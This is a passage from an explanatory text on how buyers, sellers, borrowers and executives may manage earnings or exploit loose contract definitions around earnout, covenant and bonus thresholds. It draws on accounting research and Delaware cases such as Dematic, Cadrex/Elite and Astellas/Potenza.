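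Estimates can also fall because they began too high. Ferguson, Hu and Lam (2024) found in *Fair Value of Earnouts* that a significant share of buyers in Australia overstated what they would owe and later reversed the excess, which they reported as operating gains. Suppose a buyer expects to pay $2 million but records a debt of $3 million. A year later it can cut the debt to $2 million and add $1 million to its profit, even though neither the acquired business nor the expected payment has changed. This misleads the buyer's own investors, while the sellers lose nothing.

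The same accounting makes downward accrual management harder to find. Since the American rules changed in 2009, the gain a buyer books when it avoids paying an earnout has counted as an accrual that raises earnings, because it brings in no cash. Suppose the buyer avoids a $2.5 million payment by inflating the acquired company's warranty estimate by $500,000. If it had recorded the full payment as a liability, its group accounts would show a $500,000 accrual lowering earnings and a $2.5 million accrual raising them. Coelho and Loureiro's sample includes years before and after the change, so these offsetting gains may partly explain why they found less accrual management than real management.

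### Sellers who stay on as managers

Sellers who still run the business can raise EBITDA, within the accounting rules, simply by making goods that nobody has ordered.

Suppose the water-testing company sells 60,000 kits a year and spends $1.2 million on factory rent and supervisors, however many kits it makes. Under GAAP, it assigns each kit a share of that cost and records the share as an expense only when it sells the kit. If it makes 60,000 kits, each share is $20, and the whole $1.2 million counts against this year's earnings. If it makes 80,000 and still sells 60,000, each share is $15, so only $900,000 counts this year. The company records the other $300,000 as part of the value of the 20,000 unsold kits.

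| | 60,000 kits made | 80,000 kits made |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed factory cost per kit | $20 | $15 |
| Fixed cost charged to this year's earnings | $1.2 million | $0.9 million |
| EBITDA | $2.3 million | $2.6 million |
| Earnout | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Unsold kits | 0 | 20,000 |

The sellers' payment doubles, and the buyer is left with inventory it may never sell and has to pay for the materials in it. Researchers therefore treat unusually high production costs as a sign that earnings were managed upward. A seller could get a similar result by skipping maintenance, cutting research, or offering customers easy credit to buy early.

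There is less evidence of manipulation by sellers than by buyers. Acquired businesses seldom publish their own accounts, so outsiders have little data to test. A buyer who suspects inflated results can refuse to pay, and then the public learns of the suspicion only if the seller sues. Seller manipulation is easier to study in China because sellers there often guarantee the acquired company's profits and must compensate the buyer for a shortfall. Feng and colleagues note that earlier research on earnings management after acquisitions focused on these guarantees.

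A seller's defeat in an earnout dispute is weak evidence of manipulation, because the company may simply have missed its target. In a recent Delaware case, Suresh Katta, the founder of the clinical data company Saama Technologies, claimed an earnout of nearly $68 million in a dispute with the Carlyle Group, an investment firm. In October 2026, Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported that the court had rejected the claim and awarded the company about $7.3 million. Law360 Pulse's *How Paul Weiss' 'Flip The Script' Tactic Beat $68M Earnout Bid* reported that Carlyle's lawyers credited a strategy of going on the offensive. Neither report accuses Katta of inflating Saama's results.

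*In re Saama Technologies Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026) is better evidence of how far experts can disagree about a number. Before the trial, the two sides argued over how Saama should have recorded revenue from one contract, and over spreadsheets of its profit margins that the plaintiff said were unverified and made for the lawsuit. According to the judge's letter, the defendants worried that the plaintiff's accounting expert would change position at trial. Until then, the expert had said that it was impossible to conclude how the contract's revenue should be treated. If an expert who has studied a contract for a lawsuit can't say how much revenue it produced in a given period, a manager who picked the more favorable answer at the time was not necessarily dishonest.

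### Buyers on trial

Court cases can reveal motives that don't show up in financial accounts, but they are a poor guide to how common manipulation is. Parties sue when the sums are large and the evidence looks promising, and they settle many of those cases privately. A seller who reaches trial may also fail to prove what the buyer intended. P6, which made software for clinical trials, sold itself to PRA in a deal with an earnout and then missed the target. P6's representative argued that PRA had acted after the merger with the primary purpose of frustrating the earnout. In 2025, after a trial, a Delaware judge held that the representative had not proved this.

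The sellers of SwervePay, an electronic payments company, won their case on different grounds, by proving that the buyers had deceived them before they signed. The buyers had overstated the volume of payments by tens of billions of dollars, and the parties had based the earnout targets on those figures. SwervePay missed the targets. In July 2026 the judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re SwervePay Acquisition, LLC* (2026) awarded the sellers the lost earnouts as damages. Law360's *SwervePay Sellers Awarded $120M In Merger Fraud Suit* reports that the award was more than $120 million and that the judge called the buyers' intent to induce the sellers into the deal "plain as day".

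An inflated forecast helps a buyer because sellers accept less cash upfront when they expect a large earnout. Sellers who think they have an 80% chance of collecting $10 million may value the promise at $8 million. If the true chance is 10%, the promise is worth $1 million, and they have given up $7 million of the price. The buyer can then run the business properly, keep honest accounts and still pay no earnout. A researcher who examined the business's earnings during the earnout period would find no sign of manipulation.

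## What happens near thresholds in loans and bonus plans?

Researchers who study earnouts rarely see the acquired company's results, so they can't tell how close it came to its target. They have better data on loans and executive bonuses, because public companies sometimes disclose both the threshold and the result. With enough of these disclosures, researchers can look for bunching by counting the results on each side of the threshold.

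### Counting the results on each side

Suppose a researcher finds 784 companies whose managers earn a bonus if EBITDA reaches a threshold, and sorts the companies by how far their EBITDA was from it. The counts in this table are invented.

| EBITDA compared with the threshold | Companies | Expected without a threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4% below | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| 2–3% below | 88 | 88 | 0 |
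| 1–2% below | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| 0–1% below | 60 | 96 | −36 |
| 0–1% above | 136 | 100 | +36 |
| 1–2% above | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| 2–3% above | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| 3–4% above | 112 | 112 | 0 |

To estimate how many companies would have landed in each group without a bonus, the researcher leaves out the two groups beside the threshold and fits a smooth line to the rest. Here the counts rise by four from each group to the next, so the line predicts 96 and 100 for the two omitted groups. Counts of that size usually vary by about ten by chance, but the actual counts each differ from the prediction by 36.

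Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, turned this comparison into a formal test. In simplified form, it is:

τ = (*change at the threshold* − *average change nearby*) / *standard deviation of the changes nearby*

In the example, the count rises by 76 at the threshold. The other changes from group to group are 4, 4, −32, −32, 4 and 4, which average −8 and have a standard deviation of 18.6. The rise at the threshold is 84 above that average, so τ is 84/18.6, or about 4.5. A value above 2 would be unusual if the distribution were smooth.

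The test doesn't identify which companies moved. About 100 of the 136 just above the threshold would have finished there anyway, so a company picked at random from that group has roughly a one in four chance of having crossed because of the bonus. The test also doesn't show whether the companies that crossed because of the bonus changed their accounts or sold more goods.

Degeorge and colleagues tested whether the quarterly earnings per share of 5,387 companies between 1974 and 1996 bunched at thresholds that matter to investors, whether or not a contract mentions them. Earnings bunched at a profit of one cent a share (τ = 4.36), at the level of the same quarter a year earlier (6.61) and at stock analysts' average forecast (5.63). The profit threshold seemed to matter most, because results bunched there whether or not a company had met the other two. The analysts' forecast mattered only to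 companies that had met both of the others.

The way researchers prepare the data can also create a false cluster. To compare companies of different sizes, they often divide earnings per share by the share price. But companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent. One cent is 0.2% of a $5 share and 0.02% of a $50 share, while zero divided by any price is still zero. The division therefore spreads out the other results but leaves all the zeros at the same value. Degeorge and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the gap just below zero in a well-known study by Burgstahler and Dichev (1997).

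### Loans

*Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (Dichev and Skinner, 2002) tested whether borrowers act to avoid breaking their loan covenants. Dichev and Skinner took loan terms from Dealscan, a commercial database, and calculated each borrower's slack, the distance between its result and the limit. They concentrated on net worth and the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term liabilities) because both looked easy to calculate. Results clustered just within the limits, and they concluded that the evidence clearly supported the idea that borrowers deliberately avoid violations. They also found that lenders set covenants tightly.

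Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study but varied the width of the groups, the calculation of slack and the statistical test. The original finding mostly survived, though it was sensitive to the width of the groups. It also held for 2000 to 2019, except that they found no support for deliberate avoidance in the most common covenant, a limit on debt relative to EBITDA. They suggest that covenants differ in how tempted borrowers are to influence the result and how easily they can do so.

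The exception may instead come from bad data. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) compares the usual database estimates with the ratios and limits that borrowers disclosed between 2000 and 2016. Of 14,623 disclosed results, 158 (1.1%) broke a covenant, while the database estimates implied a rate of 19.5%. Nearly 96% of the violations indicated by the databases had never happened.

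Most of the error arose because loan contracts define their ratios differently from the databases. For example, a company might have $10 million of short-term assets, $11 million of short-term liabilities and $5 million it could still borrow on a credit line. Its current ratio in a database would be 0.91, which would break a covenant minimum of 1. Many loan contracts count the unused credit as an asset, which makes the ratio 1.36. This difference was present in more than 95% of the false violations of current ratio covenants.

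In the disclosed figures, 30.0% of results fell in the group just inside the limit and only 0.6% in the group just outside. The database estimates showed no significant jump. The disclosed figures also showed bunching at debt-to-EBITDA limits, where Bordeman and Demerjian had found none. The estimated debt-to-EBITDA ratio was wrong by more than 10% at least half the time, and errors that large could easily hide bunching by mixing results from the two sides of a limit.

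The disclosed figures are the better evidence on this point, but only about 10.5% of the quarterly records included them, and the companies that disclosed them were larger, riskier and deeper in debt than the rest. The ratio of 30.0 to 0.6 also overstates how many borrowers changed their results, because lenders sometimes loosen a limit before a borrower breaks it, and the borrower then stays within the limit without any change in its accounts. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* found moderate evidence of this.

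Some borrowers say they would act to stay within their covenants. Vishay Intertechnology, which makes electronic components, wrote in its 2010 annual report that it could do so by measures including "deferral of capital expenditures and other discretionary spending". A lender might welcome this kind of deliberate avoidance, since a borrower close to its limit probably should conserve cash. If Vishay had instead lowered its estimate of how much customers would fail to pay, the lender would have been no safer. Either action could produce the same bunching of borrowers just inside their covenant limits.

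To separate the two, researchers again use models that estimate abnormal accruals and spending. *Impact of proximity to debt covenant violation on earnings management* reports more accrual and real earnings management among companies that were close to a violation or already in default than among companies far from one. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies in trouble would have unusual accounts even without manipulating them.

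Borrowers have good reason to fear a violation. Earlier research concluded that lenders enforced only about one in ten violations, counting a violation as enforced if the borrower disclosed it. After *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* removed the false violations, the rate rose to about 94%. Share prices also reacted badly to real violations, and renegotiation became more likely.

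Fewer borrowers may now be close to a limit. Griffin, Smith and Nini (2019) found that the average loan package for an American public company had about half as many financial covenants in 2016 as in 1997. Borrowers were also more than twice as far from their remaining limits at signing. Dichev and Skinner described the tight covenants of an earlier market.

### Bonuses

A chief executive's bonus plan typically has a threshold below which it pays nothing, a target that earns the expected bonus, and a maximum. Paul Healy's *The effect of bonus schemes on accounting decisions* (1985) predicted that managers would raise earnings between the threshold and the maximum. Above the maximum, they would save earnings for a later year, like sellers who have passed an earnout's cap. If they were too far below the threshold to reach it, they would lower earnings further, which accountants call taking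 a big bath. Recording next year's costs early makes the next bonus easier to earn.

Degeorge and colleagues built a two-year model with similar predictions. In it, an executive can raise this year's earnings only by giving up a larger amount next year, and still does so when earnings would otherwise fall slightly below the threshold. Managers far from the threshold also have reasons to adjust earnings, so counting only the results near it would miss part of the effect.

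As predicted, Healy found lower accruals among managers who had a reason to reduce earnings. Later studies conflicted with one another, as Ma and Olson recount in *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (2026). Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995) found some evidence that managers above the maximum reduced earnings, but none that managers below the threshold did. Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995) found that managers below the threshold raised earnings, as if to smooth out a bad year. Guidry, Leone and Rock (1999) studied the business units of one large conglomerate, and their results supported Healy's.

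Part of Healy's result could be arithmetic. Accruals are a component of earnings, so a company with unusually negative accruals is more likely to finish below its threshold, whatever its manager intended. Ma and Olson point out that comparing each company with its industry doesn't solve the problem. A recession in manufacturing could push most manufacturers below their thresholds and also change their accruals. If all of them then took a big bath, each would look normal beside the others.

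Bennett, Bettis, Gopalan and Milbourn (2017) avoided accrual models by counting results near the goals in bonus plans. According to Ma and Olson, the study found that companies were much more likely to narrowly beat a goal than to narrowly miss it, at both thresholds and targets. This is good evidence that results bunch just above the goals, but it doesn't show how the companies reached them.

Ma and Olson looked at one way of reaching these thresholds, the tax estimate. Each quarter, American companies must estimate their tax rate for the full year, and tax is one of the last accounts they close. Suppose a company earns $100 million before tax, and its third-quarter estimate of the tax rate was 30%. At that rate, it would earn $70 million after tax. If the manager's bonus begins at $71 million, a final estimate of 29% is enough to reach it. Ma and Olson treated earnings at the third-quarter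 rate as unmanipulated, and the later change in the rate as the manipulation.

Ma and Olson applied this method to 948 annual results from 2010 to 2017 of large American companies that based bonuses on after-tax GAAP earnings. Companies that missed the threshold raised their tax estimates more when they were further below it, as Healy's big bath hypothesis predicts. Companies in the bonus range lowered theirs. Ma and Olson found no sign that managers of companies above the maximum were saving earnings for later.

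In 71% of the bonus plans whose payment schedules were available, reaching the threshold triggered a lump sum, while in the others the bonus started at zero and rose gradually. The average payment on reaching the threshold, across all these plans, was 28.7% of the target bonus. Among companies in the bonus range, only those with lump sums lowered their tax estimates by a statistically significant amount. This fits the arithmetic of earnouts with fixed payments.

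Ma and Olson also report that companies responded most strongly when they would have fallen short of the threshold at the third-quarter tax rate. This result is less informative because they placed such a company in the bonus range only if its final earnings reached the threshold, which could happen only if its tax rate fell. A company that was $1 million short entered the group only if its tax expense fell by at least $1 million. The shortfall would therefore be strongly linked to the drop in tax expense even if every change in the tax rate had an innocent cause. The comparison between lump sums and gradual bonuses is more persuasive because Ma and Olson sorted companies the same way under both kinds of plan.

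The big-bath result has an innocent explanation too. Accounting rules require a company to write down tax benefits it no longer expects to use, so a bad year can raise its tax expense even if managers aren't trying to protect next year's bonus. Ma and Olson accept that unexpected events can change the rate, but expect them to add noise rather than bias.

Managers also have reasons other than bonuses to raise earnings. Among companies in the bonus range, 52.4% would have met analysts' forecasts at the third-quarter tax rate, and 59.1% actually met them. A manager who lowered the tax estimate may have wanted the bonus, a higher share price or both.

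### Is bunching manipulation?

Researchers have established that company results bunch at or just past the thresholds in investors' benchmarks, loan covenants and bonus goals, but they disagree about the causes. A sales team that is slightly short in December may work harder to earn its bonus, as the plan intends. Boards and lenders can also set or change a threshold so that an ordinary result just meets it. Degeorge and colleagues mention reports of executives talking analysts' forecasts down before announcing earnings, which lets some companies beat the lowered forecasts.

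Researchers also dispute accrual models more broadly. Ray Ball (2013) called the belief that earnings management is rife one of the most incorrect in the accounting literature. In Gerakos and colleagues' summary, Ball objected that the estimated amounts were implausibly large and many of the assumptions unreasonable. Auditors see far more of a company's records than academics do and have reasons to look for misreporting, yet apparently they don't find it. Gerakos and colleagues add that no strong evidence connects the jump in reported earnings at investors' thresholds to discretionary accruals.

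They reply with a test that doesn't require splitting one year's earnings into honest and managed parts. Managed earnings have to reverse, and how they reverse depends on what the manager did. In their example, a company normally has revenue of $100 and expenses of $60. In the second year, revenue falls to $90 for reasons outside the manager's control.

| Reported earnings | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
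|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | $40 | $30 | $40 | $110 |
| Manager understates bad debts by $10 | $40 | $40 | $30 | $110 |
| Manager cuts advertising by $10 | $40 | $40 | $25 | $105 |

The manager who understates bad debts only delays the expense until customers fail to pay. The cut in advertising saves $10 in the second year but reduces sales by $15 in the third. A researcher can therefore check whether a later fall in earnings comes from accruals or from cash flows.

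Gerakos and colleagues tested this by comparing two groups of companies with similar small rises in profit, one with growing sales and one without. For each extra dollar of current earnings, earnings in the group without sales growth grew by about 14 cents less over the next year. Both accruals and cash contributed to the difference. A second test compared companies that met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts, or beat them by a cent, with companies that missed by one or two cents. The difference was about 9 cents per dollar and came through accruals alone. Managers can still change an estimate in the last weeks of a quarter, when they have little time to change the business.

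This answers part of Ball's criticism. If companies adjust profits through both accounting and business decisions, a total adjustment that looks implausibly large may consist of two moderate ones. But a company that wins one unusually large order will probably also earn less the following year, and companies without sales growth may have less durable profits for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Given this evidence, some manipulation near investors' thresholds is likely, but the amount is uncertain. Gerakos and colleagues didn't test loan or bonus thresholds.

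### What happens afterward

If managers borrow earnings from next year, next year's results should be worse. Degeorge and colleagues examined companies that matched the previous year's earnings per share or beat them by up to four cents. Their median growth in the following year was 8 cents a share, compared with 13 cents for companies that had missed by one to five cents. The stronger group would normally be expected to do at least as well. Companies that had beaten the previous year by five to nine cents grew by 9 cents, but the difference between 8 and 9 cents could be due to chance.

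Big baths could explain some of that difference, because a company that lowers its earnings further in a bad year can more easily improve on them the next year. The sample also included only companies whose last quarter had improved, so those that still missed for the year may have been recovering quickly. Degeorge and colleagues repeated the test with companies whose last quarter had improved more, and the pattern remained.

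For loans, the cost to shareholders of managing earnings to avoid a covenant violation depends on the method and on whether it works. Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva (2022), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance*, matched companies that violated a covenant with companies that faced a similar risk but avoided a violation. Violations were expensive for shareholders, apparently because lenders used the powers they gained to protect repayment at shareholders' expense. Dyreng and colleagues found little evidence that accrual management cost shareholders much. On average, shareholders did better when a high-risk company successfully used accrual management to avoid a violation than when such a company violated its covenant without managing earnings.

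Shareholders fared worse when real earnings management failed to prevent a covenant violation. A company in that position has weakened its business by cutting useful spending and must also deal with the lender. The companies that avoided a violation may have been healthier in ways the matching did not account for, which would make successful manipulation look better than it was. The comparison also leaves out the effect on the lender, who made the loan on the understanding that a violation would give an early warning and a chance to step in.

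## Which gaps in accounting definitions do parties exploit?

A party can avoid the costs and risks of changing the business or its accounts by waiting for the results and then arguing that the metric's definition covers more or less than the other side thought. The buyer usually has the first chance to do this because it prepares the calculation, and the seller then has to work out what the buyer left out.

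Many of these disputes concern one of five questions. The table shows how each could arise at the water-testing company.

| What the definition leaves open | How a dispute could arise |
|---|---|
| Which business counts | The buyer puts the company's test strips into its own kits and sells them under its own name |
| When an item counts | A utility signs an order in December, receives the kits in January and pays in March |
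| Which costs count | The buyer charges the company for a share of its head office |
| Which accounting method governs | The sellers always counted the oldest materials first, and the buyer counts the newest first |
| Which event counts | The buyer owes $500,000 if a utility "adopts" the kit, and one utility tries it in a single town |

Parties can disagree honestly about all of these terms. A judge who calls a term ambiguous means that it has at least two reasonable readings, so the ruling doesn't show that a party who chose the more profitable one acted in bad faith. Evidence of exploitation has to come from elsewhere, such as the party's messages or other conduct.

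### Which business made the sale

Buyers often acquire a company to combine it with their own, which makes its sales hard to separate from theirs. Reddwerks sold software and signal lights that help warehouse workers pick the right goods. Dematic, a much larger supplier of warehouse systems, bought Reddwerks in December 2015 for about $45 million plus an earnout (*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Dematic Corp.*, LeGrow 2022).

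The larger part of the earnout depended on orders for "Company Products" over 14 months. The sellers would receive nothing if orders were below $36 million, $10 million if orders reached $48 million, and a proportionate amount in between, so each extra dollar of orders in that range was worth about 83 cents to them. Another $3 million was held in escrow, from which Dematic could take back one dollar for each dollar of EBITDA below $9.3 million.

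These were ambitious targets for a company with $22 million of revenue in its 2015 financial year. The sellers thought they could meet them because Dematic had promised to build Reddwerks' software into its own products and give its sales force incentives to sell it. Orders that Dematic took would also count toward the targets.

The agreement defined Company Products with a list of what Reddwerks was selling at the time. Most entries were one or two words long, such as "Sorters" and "Inventory Management". After the sale, Dematic's engineers copied some of Reddwerks' code into Dematic's software, and Dematic then counted none of the combined products. It left out a contract with the sportswear company Under Armour that repeatedly named Reddwerks' functions. It counted only orders from the Reddwerks subsidiary.

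| | Dematic's calculation | The court's award |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | $37.9 million | At least $48 million (presumed) |
| Payment for orders | $1.56 million | $10 million |
| EBITDA | $4.35 million | At least $9.3 million (presumed) |
| Escrow money due to the sellers | $0 | $3 million |
| Deduction for losses the sellers had to cover | $1.56 million | $1.51 million |
| Total for the sellers, before interest | $0 | $11.49 million |

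Under Dematic's reading, it could reduce the payment by keeping its promise, because sales of a Reddwerks function stopped counting once an engineer moved it into a Dematic product. Judge LeGrow thought the sellers would not have bargained for a promise with that effect, and adopted their broader reading, which included Reddwerks code inside Dematic's products. But the judge also found Dematic's reading plausible, partly because the agreement did not specify how much of the code a combined product must contain.

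Dematic's conduct makes an innocent misreading harder to believe. Around the time of signing, the head of its North American business told sales leaders that they would not be selling Reddwerks software to existing customers "for quite some time". Dematic also withheld records that could have shown which code its engineers had reused.

Because of those missing records, the award is weak evidence of what the sellers had earned. As a sanction, LeGrow ruled that if the sellers' reading of the definition was right, the court would presume that the company had met both targets. Orders for combined products would have had to total about $10.1 million to close the gap between Dematic's figure and the top of the scale, and the trial never established whether they did.

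A definition can also fail to distinguish between kinds of sales. In March 2023 1WorldSync bought most of the assets of Webata, an e-commerce software company, and agreed to pay more if annual recurring revenue from Webata's products grew beyond its 2022 level. The payment for 2024 could reach $4.78 million. GAAP doesn't define annual recurring revenue, a popular measure among software companies, so the parties had to. Pierson Ferdinand's *Calculation Or Interpretation* (2026) reports that they settled on "the amount of predictable and recurring revenue components of recurring revenue streams".

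That definition is nearly circular. The sellers say 1WorldSync drastically reduced the total by discounting revenue from products it sold as add-ons to another subscription or as "freemium" offerings, which have a free basic version. Suppose a customer pays $1,000 a year for 1WorldSync's main service and $200 for a Webata add-on. The $200 arrives every year, so it looks recurring. But the customer might never have bought the add-on alone and may drop it when the main contract comes up for renewal, so 1WorldSync could argue that the $200 isn't predictable.

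In April 2026 a Delaware judge found the definition ambiguous because it did not distinguish between types of sales but did not rule out doing so. The judge held that a court, not an accounting firm, had to interpret it. A court could still adopt 1WorldSync's reading.

### When an order counts

Dematic's agreement was much clearer about timing. An order counted if the customer first signed a binding agreement during the 14 months and didn't cancel it before that period ended. Delivery and payment dates didn't matter. An order signed on December 30 and cancelled on January 2 would count, while one signed on January 2 would not, even if the customer kept it for ten years. Although the rule is clear, it gives each side a good reason to hurry or delay a signature.

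Revenue is harder to date. Under GAAP, a company records revenue as it delivers what it promised, and a single contract may include software, installation, training and three years of support. Somebody has to decide how much of the price belongs to each part and when the company delivered that part. The accounting expert in the Saama case would not commit to an answer on this sort of question before trial.

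Parties can dispute even the dates of the measurement period. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Decision Drawing Line Between Expert and Arbitrator* describes an earnout case in which the court had to resolve claims about the measurement period before an accountant could calculate the payment.

For a growing company, the choice of measurement dates can affect an earnout as much as a change in the business. Suppose an earnout pays a dollar for every dollar by which annual recurring revenue exceeds $4 million, and the figure climbs steadily from $4 million in January to $5 million in December. The sellers earn $1 million if the contract uses the December 31 figure and $500,000 if it uses the average for the year. A contract that refers only to "2024 recurring revenue" could mean either.

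### The $1.32 million at Elite

An acquired company usually starts to share its new owner's offices, insurance, payroll staff and executives, and the owner decides how much to charge it for them. Drafters sometimes deal with particular costs by name, but that leaves open how to treat the costs they don't name. In a dispute that reached the Delaware courts, the earnout definition of EBITDA from a 2020 sale to AM Buyer had a separate item for certain compensation and benefits costs.

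A case now awaiting trial in Delaware's Superior Court involves both shared costs and the price of work that one part of a group does for another. In May 2022 James Conlon sold Elite, which made metal parts for electronic gaming machines, for about $92 million. The buyer was Cadrex, a group of manufacturers owned by a private equity firm. The judge's opinion, Davis (2026), in *James E. Conlon and Elite Corporation v. CGI Manufacturing Buyer LLC*, gives the formula for the earnout:

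*earnout* = 6 × (*average of 2022 and 2023 EBITDA*) − $127,825,000

The multiple rose to 6.5 if 2023 EBITDA exceeded 110% of the 2022 figure. If the result was negative, Cadrex owed nothing.

Cadrex reported average EBITDA of $20.66 million, which gave an earnout of zero. Its calculation included a charge for head-office costs based on Elite's share of the group's 2023 revenue. In March 2024, after the second year had ended, Cadrex also applied a new policy on what group companies charge each other to the 2023 books, which removed about $1.32 million of Elite's gross profit. If Elite does a job for a sister company at cost, the sister company keeps the profit.

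The next table shows the effect of adding the $1.32 million back to Elite's 2023 EBITDA. The second column is arithmetic from the figures in the opinion, not a finding by the court.

| | As Cadrex reported it | With $1.32 million restored |
|---|---|---|
| Average EBITDA | $20.66 million | $21.32 million |
| Six times the average | $123.96 million | $127.92 million |
| Result after subtracting $127.825 million | −$3.865 million | $0.095 million |
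| Earnout | $0 | About $95,000 |

By Cadrex's figures, Elite needed about $1.29 million more EBITDA in 2023 before payment began. The policy removed slightly more than that in gross profit, so adding it back moves the formula's result from well below zero to just above it.

However, gross profit is sales minus the cost of the goods sold, while EBITDA also subtracts overheads such as the head-office charge. Cadrex based that charge on revenue, so if the policy lowered Elite's revenue, the charge should have fallen too. Reducing the charge by only $32,000 would bring the earnout in the second column back to zero.

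Combined with other decisions, the policy could have saved Cadrex much more than $95,000, which by itself also looks like a weak reason to rewrite a year's accounts. This is because each further dollar of EBITDA in either year adds $3 to the earnout once payment begins. Suppose the head-office charge was $1 million. Reversing the charge alone would leave the earnout at zero, and reversing the policy alone would produce $95,000, but reversing both would produce about $3.1 million.

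The higher multiple created another threshold at 10% EBITDA growth in the second year. With average EBITDA of $20.66 million, the earnout would have paid about $6.5 million if growth had exceeded 10%, so moving profit from 2022 to 2023 could have earned Conlon millions without changing total profit over the two years. Elite was probably not close to that threshold, because demand from the gaming industry fell in 2023.

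Conlon's best evidence concerns Cadrex's intentions. In August 2023 a Cadrex adviser wrote to the chief executive under the subject line "Earnout and 'Clean' Bloomingdale books" (Elite was based in Bloomingdale, Illinois). The adviser wanted to know how far the earnout was "in play" and offered to work out "what gymnastics we need". Around that time, Cadrex didn't have enough money to pay an earnout. It had also used Elite's facilities to fill orders for its other businesses, and Elite did not pursue a $5 million order that Conlon had negotiated with Konami, one of Elite's five largest customers.

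Some evidence favors Cadrex too. Besides the fall in demand, Elite's biggest customer stopped all shipments because of a defect in its gaming cabinets. The defect came from a design change Elite made before the sale. Cadrex says it adopted the intercompany policy for tax reasons. The contract allowed it to make reasonable business decisions but not to act with the purpose of avoiding the earnout or "artificially decreasing" EBITDA. In June 2026 Judge Davis ruled that a trial must determine why Cadrex acted as it did, but did not find that Cadrex had broken the contract. Cadrex also claims that Conlon committed fraud in the sale, and part of that claim will go to trial too.

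Not every lost earnout results from a gap like this. The private equity firm ACON sold the picnic cooler maker Igloo to the Swedish company Dometic in 2021 for $677 million plus an earnout of up to $223 million, according to PrivSource's *Dometic Group AB Acquires Igloo Products Corp* (2021). Dometic (2026) reported in an October announcement that the Delaware Court of Chancery had rejected all of the seller's claims after a trial, but that result doesn't show that the dispute was about a definition.

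### Past practice or GAAP

Many contracts require accounts that comply with GAAP and are consistent with the company's past practice. If the past practice broke GAAP, nobody can satisfy both requirements.

This problem led to a dispute over more than $2 billion in *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2017. The case concerned a purchase price adjustment, but an earnout with the same wording could raise the same question. Westinghouse had bought a Chicago Bridge subsidiary that was helping it build nuclear power plants. It paid nothing at closing, and the price depended on how far the subsidiary's working capital at closing was above or below a target of $1.174 billion.

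Chicago Bridge calculated that Westinghouse owed it about $428 million. Westinghouse calculated that Chicago Bridge owed it more than $2 billion, mainly on the grounds that the subsidiary's earlier accounting had not complied with GAAP.

A little algebra shows why the choice mattered so much. Suppose true working capital was *W*₀ when the parties set the target and *W*₁ at closing, and the old accounting method overstated it by *e* on both dates. If accountants use the old method throughout, the error cancels out:

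(*W*₁ + *e*) − (*W*₀ + *e*) = *W*₁ − *W*₀

If they correct the method only at closing, the whole error looks like a loss that occurred after signing:

*W*₁ − (*W*₀ + *e*) = (*W*₁ − *W*₀) − *e*

The Delaware Supreme Court sided with Chicago Bridge. It read the adjustment as a narrow tool for measuring changes in the business between signing and closing, which required consistent accounting. The court also relied on Westinghouse's agreement not to sue after closing over the accuracy of the subsidiary's accounts. A recalculation under GAAP would have let Westinghouse recover much the same money through the adjustment.

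An earnout has the same weakness if the parties set the threshold using one accounting method and measure the result using another. The sellers of the water-testing company could lose their payment this way because of the change in inventory method.

Requiring consistency with past accounting preserves old mistakes as well as old choices. If the sellers had recorded sales too early every year, the buyer would have to do the same when it calculated the earnout. This would do little harm if the threshold included the same error. But if the company was growing, the amount recorded too early would grow as well, and the buyer would pay for some sales that belonged to the following year.

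### "The disease or condition"

Milestones that depend on an event leave accountants less to argue about, but the parties still have to define the event. In 2018 the drug company Astellas bought Potenza, which was developing cancer treatments, for $164.4 million upfront. It agreed to pay another $80 million when it started the first Phase II trial of any Potenza product, and $35 million when it started the first Phase II trial of a different product. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe and at what dose, while Phase II trials look for early signs that it works.

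Astellas called its trials Phase 1b, not Phase II, and added "expansion cohorts", which are further groups of patients who join an early trial. Potenza's former shareholders argued that these cohorts had turned the studies into Phase II trials. In some of the studies, Astellas had used a statistical method named "Bayesian Optimal Phase 2".

The shareholders lost that argument in March 2026. Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026) explains that the contract defined a Phase II trial as one designed to evaluate safety and preliminary efficacy in patients with "the disease or condition" under study. The judge held that the word "the" limited the definition to trials of one specific disease. Each of Astellas's trials had enrolled patients with several kinds of cancer, so none counted as a Phase II trial. McCarter & English, which represented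 Astellas, adds that the court rejected the shareholders' attempt to rely on industry practice and expert testimony.

On this reading, a small trial in lung cancer alone could trigger the $80 million payment, while a much larger trial in lung, prostate and ovarian cancer could not, even if Astellas learned more about the drug from it. Astellas may have had good scientific reasons for its trial design, since a drug that works through the immune system might help against several cancers. But the buyer designs the trials, so a definition that depends on their design gives it some control over whether it pays.

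The judge found it plausible that Astellas had designed the trials to avoid the Phase II payments for products that didn't go on to Phase III. This would have turned a payment for entering Phase II into a payment for reaching Phase III. Suppose the payment is $80 million and a drug that enters Phase II has a 30% chance of reaching Phase III. When the trial starts, the sellers are owed $80 million under the original promise. If the buyer can run the same tests under another name and pay only for drugs that advance, the promise is worth $24 million on average.

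The claim that Astellas acted in bad faith therefore survived, but the shareholders may have brought it too late. They had three years to sue and did so in September 2023, although under their own theory the milestones had been due by November 2019. They answer that Astellas told them in January 2020 that it had reached no milestones and that a "global Phase 1 study" was under way. Bloomberg Law's *Astellas Headed to Trial in Deal Case Worth Up to $115 Million* (2026) reports that Astellas may have used misleading terminology to keep them from suing in time. The label "Phase 1" could have helped Astellas both by making the payments look as if they weren't due and by delaying the lawsuit past the deadline.

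### Add-backs in loans

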